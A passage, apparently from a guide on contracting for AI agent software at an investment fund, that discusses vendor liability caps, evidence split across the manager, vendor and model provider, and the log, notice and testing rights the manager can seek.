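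Many software contracts cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees the customer paid. If the example fund pays $300,000 a year under such a cap, it could recover only a small part of a multimillion-dollar loss, even if the vendor's faulty permission check caused it.

The evidence may also be split among the companies. The manager has the approval record, the vendor has the tool calls, and the model provider may keep prompts only briefly. The manager's contract should therefore give it a searchable copy of the full log, notice before a model or tool changes, permission to run security tests, and quick notice of incidents. Before signing, the manager can ask the vendor to run one practice order and hand over every record listed in the table at the start of this section.
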